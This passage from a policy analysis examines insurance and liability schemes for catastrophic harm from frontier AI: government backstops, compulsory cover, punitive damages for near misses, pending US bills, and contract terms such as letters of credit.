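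The main danger is a hidden subsidy. Suppose the government promises to pay $100 billion of losses above what others cover. If the chance of a disaster that large is 1 in 1,000 a year, the promise costs an average of $100 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100, it costs $1 billion. A government that set premiums using the lower figure when the higher one was right would be subsidizing developers by $900 million a year. To charge careful developers less, it would also have to know how much the risk differs between developers. Trout suggests that prediction markets might help set these premiums, but says they need considerable work first.

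CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing if the worst losses never came, but this overlooks how developers might behave if they expected taxpayers to pay. However, Trout and colleagues point out that the government can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so developers already have an unwritten promise of help that they don't pay for. Charging them a premium for a written promise could reduce this subsidy if the premium were high enough.

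Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, insurance law scholars whom CSIS quotes, think worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyber risk. Their argument is a good reason not to subsidise ordinary AI insurance, but paying small claims is little evidence that insurers could pay for a catastrophe.

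The nuclear scheme's liability limit is also controversial. Weil argues that a limit makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims, because a developer has no financial reason to prevent damage above it. Trout favours a limit to keep insurance affordable, but would set it well above what a developer could pay, and doubts that raising it much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. How much they disagree in practice depends on the amount. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, so a $200 billion limit would hardly change its incentives. A $16 billion limit, about what the nuclear scheme can pay, would remove most of them.

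### Trout's narrow insurance mandate

Trout, who works for the insurance seller AIUC, would require only the few developers at the frontier to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophes. The main terms are:

- at least about $2 billion of cover
- no exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or for widespread failures of AI agents
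- an insurer with an A.M. Best rating of A or higher
- no captives, since they would not be an independent check on the developer

Trout hopes developers would respond by forming a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government could make insurers form a joint pool, as nuclear insurers did, though premiums would then be higher.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for about 6% to 10% of the policy limit a year. Trout expects the market to fail above roughly $500 million without a mutual or a joint pool. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Nuclear operators pay about 0.2% of the limit for their liability cover.

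The extra $2 billion would add little protection for victims of a developer as rich as Anthropic, which could pay that sum itself. The mandate is therefore worthwhile mainly if the insurer's inspections change what the developer does. The mandate would do more for victims of a smaller developer, but the premium could keep that developer out of the market. Trout suggests that the amount of cover could depend on how much AI work a company does.

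Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about pricing apply here too, though Trout replies that a government agency would face the same problem. Trout's argument that even crude premiums discourage risky growth is weak at these prices. A $200 million premium would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, too little to slow its growth. Conditions of cover could matter more, because a developer that couldn't get insurance would be breaking the law.

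A mandate could also give governments an excuse not to regulate AI themselves. Trout shares this concern but argues that private and public regulation can support each other, as they did with airbags. The history of nuclear power supports a mandate only in addition to public inspection, since federal regulators never left plant safety to the insurers.

Insurers with billions at stake might instead lobby for laws that limit their customers' liability. Trout cites a study of US liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found little evidence that insurers had much influence. This is reassuring, but it may not apply here, because those insurers were not in a joint venture with a handful of very rich companies.

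### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's plan to make developers pay punitive damages after near misses doesn't need an insurer but, as explained in the previous section, it works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists further weaknesses of liability. Developers might move to countries with weaker laws, and victims might be unable to collect from a company with few assets in their country. The threat of damages also gives developers little reason to fund safety research that competitors can copy, and it has little influence on AI projects run by governments. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. If near misses prove rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval for new models, as for new medicines.

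US constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be lawful. If the injured patients in Weil's drug-trial example won $10 million, a court that followed this guideline could add at most about $90 million. The calculation in the previous section required $20 billion for each near miss, even when there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. The limit is not absolute, because courts have sometimes considered harm that could have happened but didn't. Still, Weil's proposal would probably require the law to change.

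Punitive damages may also conflict with insurance. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recommend both wider punitive damages and compulsory insurance for some uses of AI in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*. Several of them work for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or its research arm, which could gain from compulsory cover. Trout and colleagues observe that limiting or banning punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure. An insurer can hardly predict what a court will add for a disaster that never happened, though it can estimate what injured patients might win.

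### Whether any law requires AI insurance

As of December 2026, no US federal or state law appears to require AI vendors or frontier developers in general to carry liability insurance. Some narrower rules do exist. California, for example, requires companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance or otherwise. CSIS reported in September that the federal government had no position on whether AI insurance should expand.

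Recent American proposals deal mostly with who is liable:

- The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, as Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports. Companies are likely to fight over who pays.
- A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate plan for catastrophic risks on the same day.
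- A Michigan bill would let young people and their guardians sue for harm from certain chatbots and seek punitive damages (*2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*).
- The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model state bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers liable without fault for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. Its key provisions don't include compulsory insurance.

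The institute's bill would also void contracts that make others indemnify a frontier developer. That would help AI vendors and their customers, because a developer could otherwise use its supply contracts to make them pay for a catastrophe its model had caused.

An Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), would instead protect frontier developers from civil liability for disasters on a similar scale, and OpenAI supports it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill sets out requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports, which a developer could also satisfy by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements. If it became law, developers would have much less reason to insure against such disasters, because victims in Illinois would find it harder to claim from them.

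Other governments have not gone much further. The European Parliament called in 2020 for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the European Commission left this requirement out of its proposed AI Liability Directive, which it has since withdrawn. Chinese authorities issued guidelines in March 2026 that promote specialised insurance and risk reserves for AI and other technologies. CSIS describes the guidelines as aiming to speed up the use of AI by making insurance easier to get, not to force developers to buy it.

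### What a customer's contract can add

A customer can ask a vendor for proof of funds instead of more insurance. The strongest form is a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the customer up to a set amount if the vendor doesn't. These letters are common in construction and international trade but largely untested for AI losses. If the bank charged 2% a year, a $5 million letter would cost the vendor $100,000, more than AgentInsured's estimate of $15,000 to $45,000 for the same amount of AI insurance. But the letter has no AI exclusion, and because the vendor has to repay the bank, the vendor keeps its full financial incentive to be careful. A small vendor may be unable to get a letter because the bank will want collateral.

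A frontier developer could promise to keep a minimum amount of cash and report its cash balance every quarter. The reports would alert the customer if the developer's finances got worse, but the promise wouldn't reserve any of the money for that customer.

Requiring a developer to belong to an industry pool is more speculative, since no such pool exists. For now, a contract could only require the developer to join a pool if one is formed, and should specify how much the pool must be able to pay. Membership would mainly benefit people outside the contract, so a customer may prefer to use its bargaining power to get a better indemnity.

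Large buyers could achieve more by acting together. According to CSIS, nearly all major oil ports refuse tankers without liability insurance for spills, collisions and injuries. When the United States and its European allies cut off this insurance for Iranian oil in 2012, most of the world's tankers stopped carrying that oil. Shipowners own most of the insurers that provide this cover, so mutual insurers can develop in an industry where customers insist on insurance. But treaties also require tankers to insure against oil spills, and AI buyers have no such law to support their demands.

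Suppose 200 banks each pay a frontier developer $10 million a year and jointly demand $500 million of independent catastrophe cover. At the rates that insurers quoted to Trout, the cover would cost the developer $30 million to $50 million a year. If the developer makes a 20% profit on the banks' $2 billion, it would rather pay the premium than lose that $400 million. One bank acting alone would put only $2 million of profit at risk. The plan works only if the banks are prepared to leave and have another suitable supplier.

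Competing banks that agreed to boycott a supplier could break antitrust law. A trade association could more safely publish a model clause and let each bank decide whether to use it. The clause should also allow for insurers withdrawing from the whole market, as they did after the 2001 attacks. It could give the supplier ninety days to provide a letter of credit or other security, so that a sudden shortage of insurance doesn't force every bank to switch off the same system at once.
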